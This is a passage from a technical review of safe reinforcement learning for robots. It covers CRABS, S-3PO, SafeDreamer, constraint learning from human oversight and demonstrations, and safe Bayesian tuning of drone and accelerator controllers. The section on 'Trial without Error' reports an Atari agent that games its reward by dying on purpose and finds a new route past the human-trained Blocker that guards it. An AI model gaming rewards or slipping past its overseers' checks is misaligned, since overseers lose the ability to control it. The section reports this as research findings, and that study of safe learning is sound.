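Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with two to four state variables: two with a pendulum and two in which a cart balances a pole. They chose three of the four so that the best rewards lie close to the safety limit. In one of these, the agent earns more the further the pole swings, but the pole must not fall to the horizontal. In four runs of each task, CRABS learned a reasonable policy without any violations, while the other methods often had hundreds. SAC earned more reward than CRABS on both cart tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with one they designed by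 hand, the agent did badly and had many violations.

Luo and Ma's count of zero violations starts only once the agent has a safe policy. They got this policy by running SAC for up to 100,000 steps (83 minutes at 20 Hz) and keeping the first version that proved safe. SAC does nothing to prevent violations while it learns, so a physical robot would need another way to get its first policy. For the cart tasks, the five networks also started from 500 safe runs, made by adding noise to that first policy. At up to 1,000 steps each, these runs add as much as seven hours.

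CRABS also has no proof of safety. Luo and Ma say they do not attempt one because the search for counterexamples may miss the worst case, and the range of the five predictions may not include it. They expect difficulty with larger robots, since a good model of a system with many state variables requires far more data.

### Costs the agent only imagines

The algorithm of Sun and colleagues, S-3PO, goes back to a designer's filter but tries to make it unnecessary by the end of training. A filter that corrects every unsafe action also hides the consequences, so the agent never finds out what it should avoid. S-3PO therefore charges the agent an *imaginary cost*, which is the difference between how unsafe the next state would have been with the agent's action $a$ and how unsafe it was with the corrected action $a^{*}$:

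$$\Delta\phi=\phi\big(f(s,a)\big)-\phi\big(f(s,a^{*})\big).$$

Here $f$ is a model of the dynamics, and the safety index $\phi$ is positive when the state is unsafe. The wheeled robot in the earlier example was 1.2 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and its requested action was to accelerate at 1 m/s². With $\phi=v^2/4-d$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall, accelerating would have led to an index of about 0.11, while the corrected action led to zero. The imaginary cost is therefore 0.11, and the robot learns that accelerating was a mistake without coming too close to the wall. A request for full acceleration would have produced a larger imaginary cost.

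Sun and colleagues set the allowed cost to zero for every constrained algorithm they compared. The algorithms without a filter, including CPO and a Lagrangian method, still broke the limit during training. S-3PO, which uses a filter, had no violations. By the end of training, its policy almost never triggered the filter and had a cost near zero without it.

These results require the designer to supply the safety function and a simulator that predicts the robot's motion without error. The proof that the filter always finds a safe action also assumes that at most one obstacle is dangerous at a time. After each of the 200 rounds, Sun and colleagues tested the policy without its filter for 10,000 steps. The count of training violations does not include these tests, which add 2 million steps, or 28 hours at 20 Hz. The tests are harmless in a simulator, but on a robot the early ones would expose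 an unfinished policy to real obstacles. Sun and colleagues say their next step is to experiment on a real robot.

### World models

A *world model* is a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next and what reward and cost it will receive. The agent can then practise inside the model and use each real step many times over. *SafeDreamer* (2023) combines a world model with a Lagrange multiplier, and its training works as follows:

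1. The agent acts at random to collect its first data.
2. The world model learns from recorded sequences of observations, actions, rewards and costs.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the agent plays out imaginary sequences inside the model.
4. Two critics learn from these sequences to predict future reward and future cost, and the algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier.
5. The agent runs a real episode, in which either the policy or a planner that searches with the model picks each action. It stores the results and returns to step 2.

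An earlier algorithm, LAMBDA, trains several plausible world models and judges safety by the one that predicts the highest cost. This makes the agent more careful where it has little data and the models' predictions differ.

World models can greatly reduce the data needed for training, but they don't remove the need for unsafe experience. SafeDreamer starts training with random actions, its least safe behaviour, and receives its costs from the environment. If no recorded sequence contains a collision, the model has no examples from which to learn what a collision looks like or the cost assigned to it. Once dangerous situations have been recorded, the agent can train on them thousands of times in imagination for each real encounter, as long as the model predicts them correctly. Errors matter most in rare situations, where the model has the least training data.

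A robot could avoid the random start by beginning with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data, as Wendl and colleagues assume. The methods above also differ in the knowledge they are given, which explains much of the variation in their violation counts.

| Method | Supplied before training | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | Cost signal, budget | Many, mostly before the multiplier has adjusted |
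| CPO | Cost signal, budget; a safe first policy for the theorem | Few in the tests of Achiam and colleagues, many in Safety Gym |
| SQRL, Recovery RL | Cost signal, 40,000 steps of earlier data | About as many as SAC on three of four small tasks |
| SafeDreamer | Cost signal, budget | Some are likely from the start, because the first actions are random |
| CRABS | Formula for unsafe states, safe first policy | None on four small tasks |
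| S-3PO | Formula for unsafe states, exact simulator | None with the filter on |

The two methods without violations both had a formula for safety and predicted the effect of an action before taking it, one with a learned model and the other with an exact one.

### What simulated experiments leave out

Ray and colleagues say that practical safety problems in robotics inspired the tasks in Safety Gym, but that the tasks do not reproduce them exactly. Several of the simplifications make learning easier than it would be on a real robot. For example, the standard sensor in Safety Gym is a simulated laser scanner with a separate channel for each kind of object. The program fills in these channels from its own list of objects, so the readings always distinguish a vase from a pillar. A real scanner returns distances, from which the robot would have to identify the vase, and it could make mistakes.

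The costs are simplified too. Brushing against a vase incurs a cost of 1, and so does hitting it at full speed, so the cost gives an agent no incentive to collide more gently. The simulated robot also cannot be damaged, so after a collision it continues the episode and may collect hundreds more steps of data. A damaged real robot collects no data until someone repairs it, and it may behave differently afterwards. A low cost rate in simulation therefore does not show how many of the violations a real robot would have survived.

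A simulator can rearrange the room for each episode in almost no time. A run of 10 million steps has 10,000 episodes, so someone would have to move the furniture 10,000 times to give a real robot the same variety. If the furniture stayed in place, the agent might learn only that one room.

These simplifications affect comparisons between algorithms less, since all the algorithms face the same ones. A method that commits thousands of violations in a simple simulated room will probably do no better in a real one. There is much less reason to expect that an algorithm without violations in simulation will also avoid them in a real room, because it has only been shown to learn safely when its sensors are reliable and its costs are correct.

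Training a policy in simulation and then moving it to a robot avoids the long and dangerous part of learning. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that this was the usual practice but doubted that it would be enough for robots that work among people. A simulator for such a robot has to predict how people will react when the robot comes near, including people who are startled or not looking. Ray and colleagues expected this difficulty to push researchers towards training in the real world.

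## Studies that learn the safety function from people

The owner of a freshly painted wall can see when a robot comes too close to it, but cannot write a formula for what counts as too close, and no sensor measures this. The robot therefore has to learn the safety function from people, who can block its unsafe actions, show it safe behaviour or compare recordings of possible behaviour.

### A person who blocks unsafe actions

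In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee an agent learning to play three Atari video games. At each step, the person sees the state and the action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person from records of whether they blocked each action, then permanently replaces them. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold low to keep missed catastrophes rare, so it also blocks some safe actions.

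"Trial without Error" had to invent catastrophes for its three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. William Saunders and Girish Sastry watched the first 4.5 hours of training themselves, with the game slowed down.

The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without an overseer. With an overseer, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the overseer reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At that lower rate, one failure in 10,000 steps, a robot running at 20 Hz would fail about every eight minutes.

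Road Runner was harder because the agent can profit from dying. A well-timed death makes it repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way in the top right corner of the screen. Its death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without an overseer. The Blocker had probably failed because that position looked unlike its training examples. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. With the retrained Blocker, the average death rate was 20 times lower.

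The Blocker also has to stay in place after training. In Pong, an agent that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but had no Blocker never stopped causing them. Even an agent that had mastered the game with the Blocker kept attempting about one catastrophe per hundred episodes. The attempts ended only when Saunders and colleagues switched off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. They conclude that the network periodically forgets how bad a catastrophe is.

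They estimate the human time $C$ as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rises to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms that agents are slow to reach, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

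A person's reaction time also limits how well they can oversee a robot. In 0.8 seconds, the wheeled robot takes 16 control steps and, at 2 m/s, travels 1.6 m. A person could avert the Atari catastrophes at the last moment, but cannot keep a car from hitting a wall once it is too close.

Researchers now also use human interventions to train physical robots, as in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in such systems the operator usually has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It gives these tasks to a second agent that learns alongside the policy, and keeps the person as a backup.

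### What a detour reveals

A person can demonstrate a task safely without making split-second judgements, and an algorithm can then infer what the person was avoiding. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason that if an available path would have met the demonstrator's objective better than the one taken, that path must be unsafe. The method works only if the dynamics and this objective are known.

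A small grid shows why this second requirement matters. The demonstrator starts at S, wants to reach G, and can move up, down, left or right, but never enters the same square twice. A wall blocks movement between X and B.

| S | X | G |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |

This leaves two routes, a direct one through X that takes two moves and a detour through A, B and C that takes four. The demonstrator takes the detour. X may be a staircase and therefore forbidden, or it may be a thick carpet that the demonstrator would rather not cross.

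Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the reasoning into probabilities. They assume that people usually choose routes with a high reward but sometimes choose worse ones. If $C$ is now the set of forbidden squares, the probability of a permitted route $\xi$ with reward $R(\xi)$ is

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the permitted routes. Suppose each move costs 1. If nothing is forbidden, the detour has a probability of $e^{-4}/(e^{-2}+e^{-4})$, or 12%, and three detours in a row have a probability of about 1 in 600. If X is forbidden, the detour is the only route left and its probability is 1. The algorithm therefore concludes that X is forbidden.

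However, it reaches this conclusion only because it takes the reward as given. If X is a carpet that takes 5 extra points off the demonstrator's reward, the demonstrator takes the detour with a probability of 95%. It would take about 62 detours in a row to make the staircase 20 times as likely as the carpet. If the carpet takes off 10 points, it would take about 9,000.

The difference matters as soon as the task changes. A robot that treats X as carpet with a 5-point penalty will cross it whenever this saves more than five moves, and will fall if X is a staircase. If the robot instead treats X as a staircase, it will never cross it, so a box on B will keep it from reaching G even if X is only carpet.

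Unvisited squares cause another difficulty, because the demonstrations are always most probable when everything that no demonstrator did is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time, starting with the one that most improves the fit, and stop when the next would improve it too little. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues instead use demonstrations of varied tasks. A square that one expert had no reason to visit may lie on another expert's route, which shows that it is safe. They tested this in simulation.

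Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on 100 computer-generated demonstrations in a 9 by 9 grid and on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. In the volunteer test, they learned the reward from earlier walks across the empty floor, so they could attribute the change in behaviour to the obstacle. The algorithm marked only some of the obstacle's squares as forbidden, along with three clear squares. A lower stopping threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more clear squares.

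Their formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to random outcomes and also estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

For robots with too many states to list, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of constraints with a neural network that rates each state and action as permitted or forbidden. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, an agent learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can under the current constraints. The second step lowers the network's rating of the agent's behaviour and raises its rating of the expert's. An extra term in the training objective favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour. The method needs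 no model of the dynamics, but the agent has to practise in a simulator between updates.

The experts were simulated agents, so the tests used no human time. A simulated four-legged robot with 113 state variables learned to avoid a forbidden region behind its starting point as well as its expert did. The learned constraint also worked for a different robot and for one with two disabled legs. Constraints learned by two simpler methods transferred badly, because although the new robots had no violations, the constraints were so restrictive that these robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint.

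### When the demonstrators' rewards are unknown

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is possible to infer safe behaviour from people who have different, unknown rewards but obey the same rules. For example, the demonstrations could come from one driver who turns left, another who turns right and a third who is in a hurry.

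The usual approach, inferring one penalty that all the drivers share, can fail because the right penalty depends on the reward. In the earlier Lagrangian example, the robot kept away from the wall once the penalty reached 2 per unsafe step. If the task's rewards had been twice as large, the penalty would have had to reach 4. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems no shared penalty explains the behavior of all the demonstrators, even if their rewards are known.

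Their algorithm, CoCoRL, does not try to explain the demonstrators. It describes each one's policy by the average totals of certain *features*, such as time spent close to other cars. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. If two policies stay within a limit on such a sum, any mixture of them does too. CoCoRL therefore accepts every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals:

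$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\ \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\ \ \lambda_i\ge0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathbf f(\pi)$ is the list of totals for policy $\pi$, and $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ are the demonstrators' policies.

Suppose three people steer the wheeled robot. One spends 10 seconds per run close to the painted wall and never drives fast. Another drives fast for 20 seconds but stays away from the wall, and the third does neither. CoCoRL accepts a policy with 5 seconds near the wall and 10 seconds of fast driving, which is halfway between the first two demonstrations. It rejects a policy with 10 seconds near the wall and 20 seconds of fast driving, even though each number occurred in a demonstration. The rejected policy might break a rule of the owner's that all three people obey, such as one that limits the seconds near the wall plus half the seconds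 of fast driving to 10.

The theorem guarantees that every policy in $\mathcal S$ meets all the limits, regardless of the rewards or how poorly the demonstrators performed. It also shows that $\mathcal S$ is the largest set anyone can certify as safe without further assumptions. However, the limits apply to expected total cost, so a policy in $\mathcal S$ may still have rare, severe failures. The theorem covers only the final policy, and the search for it may pass through unsafe ones. It also assumes that every demonstrator is safe and that the features include everything relevant to safety. When the feature totals are estimated from recorded runs, a policy may exceed a limit, but with high probability by no more than $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many runs.

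The demonstrations need to be good for the policy to perform well, but not for it to be safe. If the demonstrators are at least roughly optimal, the best policy in $\mathcal S$ approaches the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grows. The number needed can be large, because the demonstrations have to reveal the corners of the true safe set, which typically has on the order of $n^{d/2}$ corners for $n$ limits and $d$ features.

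Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 grids and in a simulated road junction, using computer-generated demonstrations. It consistently returned safe policies, while the methods that inferred rewards often did not. At the junction, it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the optimiser found no policy in $\mathcal S$, the car waited before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. After demonstrations of only left and right turns, CoCoRL could also drive straight on safely. Constraints learned among cautious drivers still applied among aggressive ones, where copying the demonstrators' policies was unsafe.

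### Preferences with reasons

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, do without both a reward and a model of the dynamics. Their task is a video game in which a car has to follow a track without driving onto the grass. The method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. A world model learns to predict the game from recordings of earlier driving, which contain no rewards.
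2. A person drives inside the world model for a few minutes and deliberately visits unsafe states.
3. The person watches pairs of short clips from these drives and answers whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person also says which is better.
4. A reward model learns from the answers. The car then plans with the two models, executes the first few actions of the best plan, and plans again.

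The reward model gives the two clips total rewards $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$, and predicts that the person prefers the first with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}.$$

Training pushes the model's prediction $p$ towards a label $\mu$. The label is 1 if only the first clip is safe, and 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first. To predict 0.75, the model needs a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives exactly 1, so training keeps increasing the reward difference between safe and unsafe clips.

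Kazantzidis and colleagues claim as a theorem that safety labels make the model prioritize safety. Their proof shows that these labels have a stronger effect on an uncertain model, but it does not establish a limit on safety violations. The method also includes safety in the reward, so a large enough gain in progress can outweigh it.

To train DROPJ, one person drove in the world model for five minutes, then answered 500 questions in about 66 minutes. In ten test runs, the resulting policy drove on the grass significantly less than policies trained on preferences without reasons. It was more cautious, and earned less reward than the best of them. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward earned more still, but drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps during training. DROPJ never did so during training because it practised only inside the world model.

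A second person labelled the same clips, and the policy trained on those answers stayed off the grass in its tests. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, often because the world model had produced faulty images or the case was unclear. They disagreed on only 2% of the pairs that both answered and that included at least one unsafe clip. This low rate matters because the method broke down when Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately made more than 15% of these answers wrong. Corrupting 60% of the answers about two safe clips did much less damage.

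In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the person answered up to 1,500 questions, which takes almost four hours at the measured rate, but violations still occurred. With one setting of the weights, the car avoided all other cars but still hit a few potholes and drove on the grass more often.

### Human time and robot time

Human labels can replace a missing sensor, but there is little evidence that they reduce the experience an agent needs to learn its task. The person in Road Runner watched for 4.5 hours, while the agent played for more than 16 million frames, or nine days at 20 Hz. The world model for the simpler car game used 600 recordings of 1,000 steps each, or 8.3 hours at that rate. For a robot, relying on labels therefore mostly adds a shortage of labels to the existing shortage of experience. The two shortages can also make each other worse, since a cautious robot gives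 its overseer few dangerous examples to label.

The car game, however, offers some evidence that DROPJ can work with less data. With 25 recordings, or 21 minutes of driving at 20 Hz, it lost little reward and still mostly avoided the grass, but with 10 it could barely drive. This result came from a simple track, and the version with obstacles normally needed more recordings.

Lindner and colleagues argue that unlabelled demonstrations are often easier to obtain than labelled ones. This is plausible for cars, because people already drive them every day. A new type of robot has no existing demonstrations, so collecting each hour of them takes an hour of both a person's and the robot's time. Recordings of safe driving are also not enough to train a world model that has to predict accidents. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging harmless accidents, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam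 barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

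## Robot experiments that tune a few controller parameters

Learning a whole policy can take weeks of robot time. But many robots already have an engineer-designed controller with a few parameters that somebody has to set by hand. If an algorithm tunes only those parameters, a physical robot can supply the data in minutes. *Bayesian optimisation* does this with a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, of how the parameters affect performance. After each trial, it updates the model and uses it to choose the next settings to try. SafeOpt is a version that tries only settings it can certify as safe using the model.

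*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies published up to 2025 that tuned controllers directly on hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration.

### A drone with two gains

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* describes the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone. The controller computes the tilt it requests from the drone as

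$$u=k_1(x-r)+k_2\,\dot x,$$

where $x$ is the position, $r$ the target and $\dot x$ the speed. The gain $k_1$ sets how hard the drone steers towards the target, and $k_2$ damps the motion. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. Its score combined the errors in its position and motion with the control effort.

The starting gains, both −0.4, gave a stable but poor controller. A setting counted as safe if it did not score much worse than the starting controller, since an unstable drone would score far worse over five seconds. The limit had to be somewhat below the starting score, or the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring gains as safe.

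In 30 trials, or two and a half minutes of flight, SafeOpt found controller gains that made the drone's response fast and smooth, without trying an unsafe setting. It chose from 10,000 combinations of two gains, which deliberately included positive values that were certain to cause a crash. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with both gains at 0.1, where its model's uncertainty was highest and the drone was unstable.

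In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) then tuned a nonlinear controller, also with two parameters, a damping ratio and a time constant that sets how quickly the drone tries to reach its target. When they measured both performance and safety by the tracking error alone, the algorithm moved towards short time constants. These track the target closely but amplify sensor noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. The safety theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only the quantity that the designer chose to measure.

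Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second safety function, $g_2 = 0.5-\max_t|\omega_t|$, where $\omega_t$ is the drone's turning rate in radians per second. With this limit, the algorithm stopped before reaching dangerous settings. It improved the response by increasing the damping, which allowed a slightly shorter time constant. The limit left little room, because the drone could hardly make the one-metre move with a peak turning rate below 0.4 radians per second.

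They also had the drone fly in a circle, with the same limit on turning rate and a limit of 0.2 m on average tracking error. Adding flying speed as an input to the Gaussian process let the algorithm use data from slow flights to choose safe settings for faster ones, and so raise the speed from 1 to 1.8 m/s. Above that speed, the tracking error exceeded its limit.

### Why thirty trials can be enough

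Each five-second trial on the drone contained 350 control steps, but the algorithm reduced them to one score and one value for each additional safety limit. The controller already chose what to do at each step, so the algorithm only had to find the highest safe point of an unknown function with two inputs. Stenger and colleagues describe this as turning a dynamic problem into a static one. The 30 trials came to 10,500 control steps, about a thousandth of the number an agent in Safety Gym needed to learn to drive the Point robot.

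The function also has to be smooth, so that each trial provides information about similar settings. In the drone's Gaussian process, the correlation between the scores of two settings a distance $q$ apart was

$$\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,q}{\ell}\Big)e^{-\sqrt3\,q/\ell},\qquad \ell=0.05.$$

The *length-scale* $\ell$, here 0.05, determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The correlation is 0.48 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.14 at 0.1, so a trial provides a fair amount of information about gains within 0.05 of those tested and little about those beyond 0.1. Each of the two gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, which is 14 length-scales. The search area therefore contained 196 squares one length-scale wide, and the safe region covered only some of them.

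This efficiency depends on an engineer designing a suitable controller, which Stenger and colleagues note can take considerable expertise. They also note that tuning cannot improve performance beyond what the controller's structure allows.

### Forty parameters on a particle accelerator

With 14 length-scales per parameter, four parameters give 38,416 boxes. The original form of SafeOpt also checks every point on a grid, which makes it difficult to use with more than three parameters, according to Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*. They nevertheless tuned up to 40 parameters on SwissFEL, a Swiss electron accelerator that produces short, bright X-ray pulses. Operators have to retune it repeatedly, partly because its settings drift, and this takes time away from experiments.

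The aim was to raise the energy of the pulses while keeping electron losses below a fixed threshold. Kirschner and colleagues' algorithm draws a line in a random direction through the best setting found so far and runs SafeOpt along that line. It then moves to the best point it finds and chooses a new direction. All the measurements go into the same Gaussian process, so later searches can use data from earlier ones. A grid with 100 values for each of 40 parameters would have $10^{80}$ points, while a line has only 100.

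Kirschner and colleagues report that the algorithm tuned the machine within its safety limits. SwissFEL was well suited to the method because each measurement takes less than a second, so an hour can provide more than 3,600. Some of its parameters also have overlapping effects, so fewer than 40 directions in parameter space may matter. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes further tuning at SwissFEL and at HIPA, a proton accelerator.

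Their proofs show how the number of trials depends on the number of parameters. After $K$ lines, the distance in score from the global optimum is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\Big(\frac1K\log\frac1\delta\Big)^{2/(d_e-1)}+\epsilon,$$

where $d_e$ is the number of independent directions that affect the score, $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure and $\epsilon$ the accuracy of each line search. Halving the first term takes $2^{(d_e-1)/2}$ times as many lines. Near an optimum where the score curves like a bowl, the expected error instead shrinks by a factor of about $1-1/(c\,d)$ per line, until it reaches a floor set by $\epsilon$. Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ is 1 for a perfectly round bowl and larger for an elongated one. The table assumes that every direction matters and that the bowl is round.

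| Parameters | Boxes one length-scale wide, at 14 per parameter | Global search: factor by which the lines must increase to halve the error | Near an optimum: lines needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | $3\times10^{11}$ | 23 | 7 |
| 40 | $7\times10^{45}$ | 740,000 | 28 |
| 1,000 | $10^{1146}$ | $10^{150}$ | 693 |

Tuning forty parameters is manageable if the search starts near a good setting, but the guarantee for a global search has little practical use.

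A neural network with 1,000 weights is too large to tune this way, even under favourable conditions. If the search along each line takes ten trials of five seconds, halving the error once takes 6,930 trials, or 9.6 hours. If the bowl-shaped objective curves 100 times more steeply in one direction than in another, halving the error takes 40 days. The computation for a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of trials, so 6,930 trials require about 12 million times as much computation as 30.

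Safety is even harder to ensure, because the designer has to specify in advance how sharply the safety function can change with each weight. An engineer may have a rough idea of how a damping gain affects a drone, but not of what a single weight in a network does. Berkenkamp and colleagues say their method works mainly with few parameters, both because such assumptions are hard to choose and because of the computation needed to pick the next trial.

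### How far the number of parameters has risen

Stenger and colleagues found that the vast majority of hardware studies up to 2025 tuned fewer than ten parameters, whereas simulation studies often tune more than 100. The number tuned on hardware has not risen steadily since the accelerator experiments. The largest that they know of dates from a 2021 study by Fröhlich and colleagues, which tuned a neural network controller, among others, and searched only near a starting point.

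Other groups reduce the number of parameters before they start. In a 2018 study that Stenger and colleagues cite, Rai and colleagues used simulation results to reduce a search from 50 parameters to two. This saves robot time, but only if the same combinations of parameters matter in simulation and on the robot.

Three of the 16 studies with safe exploration are from 2025. One tuned precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry, another tuned miniature race cars, and the third tuned an electric motor. The study of motion systems also accounted for changes in the machine over time, as did a 2024 experiment by Holzapfel and colleagues, in which a drone adapted its position controller as its dynamics changed. Such methods could help a robot cope with wear.

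### Reaching a separate safe region

SafeOpt can't cross a gap between two safe regions. Suppose a controller with a single gain keeps a pendulum upright for gains from 2 to 4 and from 7 to 9, but lets it fall for gains in between. If SafeOpt starts at 3, it will never try 8, even if 8 is the best setting.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get across such gaps by watching the robot during a trial and stepping in if necessary. Their algorithm learns which combinations of controller parameters and starting states are safe. It works as follows:

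1. It explores around the known safe parameters, as SafeOpt does, but also starts trials from different states. This shows from which states each setting can recover.
2. It then tries parameters far from any that it has certified, and monitors the robot's state throughout the trial.
3. If the state reaches the edge of the region from which a known setting can recover, the algorithm switches to that setting and records where the trial failed.
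4. If the trial ends without reaching the edge, the new parameters join the safe set, and the algorithm can explore around them.

Suppose earlier trials have shown that a gain of 3 can recover the pendulum from any lean of up to 10 degrees, if we ignore its speed. The robot can then try a gain of 8 and switch back to 3 if the lean reaches 10 degrees. If the lean never reaches 10 degrees, 8 is safe, and the robot has reached the second region without testing the gains in between.

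GoSafe requires more than SafeOpt, which needs only a score and a safety value after each trial. The robot must measure its full state during the trial, often enough to detect the edge of the known safe states in time, and must be able to switch controllers while moving. The safety function also has to vary smoothly with the starting state as well as with the parameters. Each state variable adds an input to the model. For a drone with two gains and four state variables, a grid with 100 values per input would have $10^{12}$ points, compared with 10,000 for the gains alone. In 2023, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues published GoSafeOpt, a more scalable algorithm for the same problem.

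Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm. GoSafe finds a nearly optimal setting with high probability, provided the best controller never takes the robot to the edge of the region where it can learn to recover. For example, if a gain of 8 briefly let the pendulum lean 12 degrees before it straightened up, and no known setting could recover from that angle, GoSafe would interrupt every such trial and reject what might be the best controller.

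### Assumptions set by hand

In most of these experiments, the theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply because the researchers set its central quantities by hand. The proof requires a wide error band, but Berkenkamp and colleagues used two standard deviations, and Baumann and colleagues used three. Stenger and colleagues say that such choices often invalidate the guarantee, although they may still make the algorithm usefully cautious.

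With a safety margin of two standard deviations, a setting exactly at the edge of the certified set has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, even if the Gaussian process model is correct. If all 30 trials were at the edge and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%. Most trials are further inside, so the true risk is lower, but 30 trials are too few to measure by how much, since 30 trials without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% per trial.

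The designers also used their judgement to set the length-scales, the noise and the typical size of the scores. For the drone's first controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that scores typically vary by 5% of the starting controller's score. Under that assumption, a score 50% below the safety limit would be ten standard deviations away, yet an unstable drone could easily score that low. The model was therefore probably wrong for part of the search area, even though it worked near the settings that the drone tried.

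Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often estimates these quantities from the data during the run. Berkenkamp and colleagues kept them fixed, because estimates from trials the algorithm selected can give an error band that doesn't contain the true function. Choosing short length-scales and high noise is safer but requires more trials. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study of an autonomous race car in which Wischnewski and colleagues attributed safety violations to incorrect settings in their Gaussian process.

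One alternative certifies controller settings as safe using a limit on how sharply the safety function can change and a bound on the noise. Menn and colleagues used it in 2024 to tune a car's steering controller. The designer still has to supply the limit, and Stenger and colleagues suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulator to find it. They consider showing how to determine an algorithm's safety settings before the first trial, outside the laboratory, an important next step.

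## Robot experiments that train a neural network policy

Tuning two gains takes a few dozen trials, but a neural network has thousands of weights. At 20 Hz, even the shortest training runs in Safety Gym would take almost six days. Several groups have still trained networks on real robots in a few hours or less. Most of their algorithms are *off-policy*, meaning they store every step the robot takes and learn from it many times, whereas PPO, TRPO and CPO discard each batch after one round of updates. Some of the robots also started with a policy or recordings prepared in advance.

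### Legged robots that learn from scratch

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a four-legged robot learned to walk in two hours without a simulator or a model of its own dynamics. The paper cautiously presents this as the first time deep reinforcement learning had achieved it on a real robot without pretraining in simulation. However, a person had to intervene hundreds of times in a single training run, according to *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020).

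A legged robot needs help when it walks out of its training area or falls over. Ha and colleagues tried to prevent both on a Minitaur, a 7 kg robot with four legs and eight motors, which they controlled at about 50 Hz. To keep it inside an area of 5 by 2 metres, they trained a forward and a backward policy together. Before each episode, a simple rule picked the policy that should carry the robot towards the centre. This worked even early in training, because a half-trained policy usually moved the robot slightly in the right direction.

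To reduce falls, they limited how far the body may tilt. In the notation of this report, their safety function is

$$g(s)=\min\big(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\ 30^\circ-|\text{roll}|\big).$$

The robot measures both angles with its own sensors, so the designer has to supply the formula for $g$ but not a model of the dynamics. A Lagrange multiplier then pushes the average of $g$ to zero or above. This limit is weak because runs in which the robot stays upright can offset a fall. If at some step the robot pitches by 5 degrees in nine runs out of ten and has fallen on its nose in the tenth, with a pitch of 90 degrees, then $g$ is 10 degrees in each of the nine runs and −75 degrees in the tenth. The average is 1.5 degrees, so the policy satisfies the limit.

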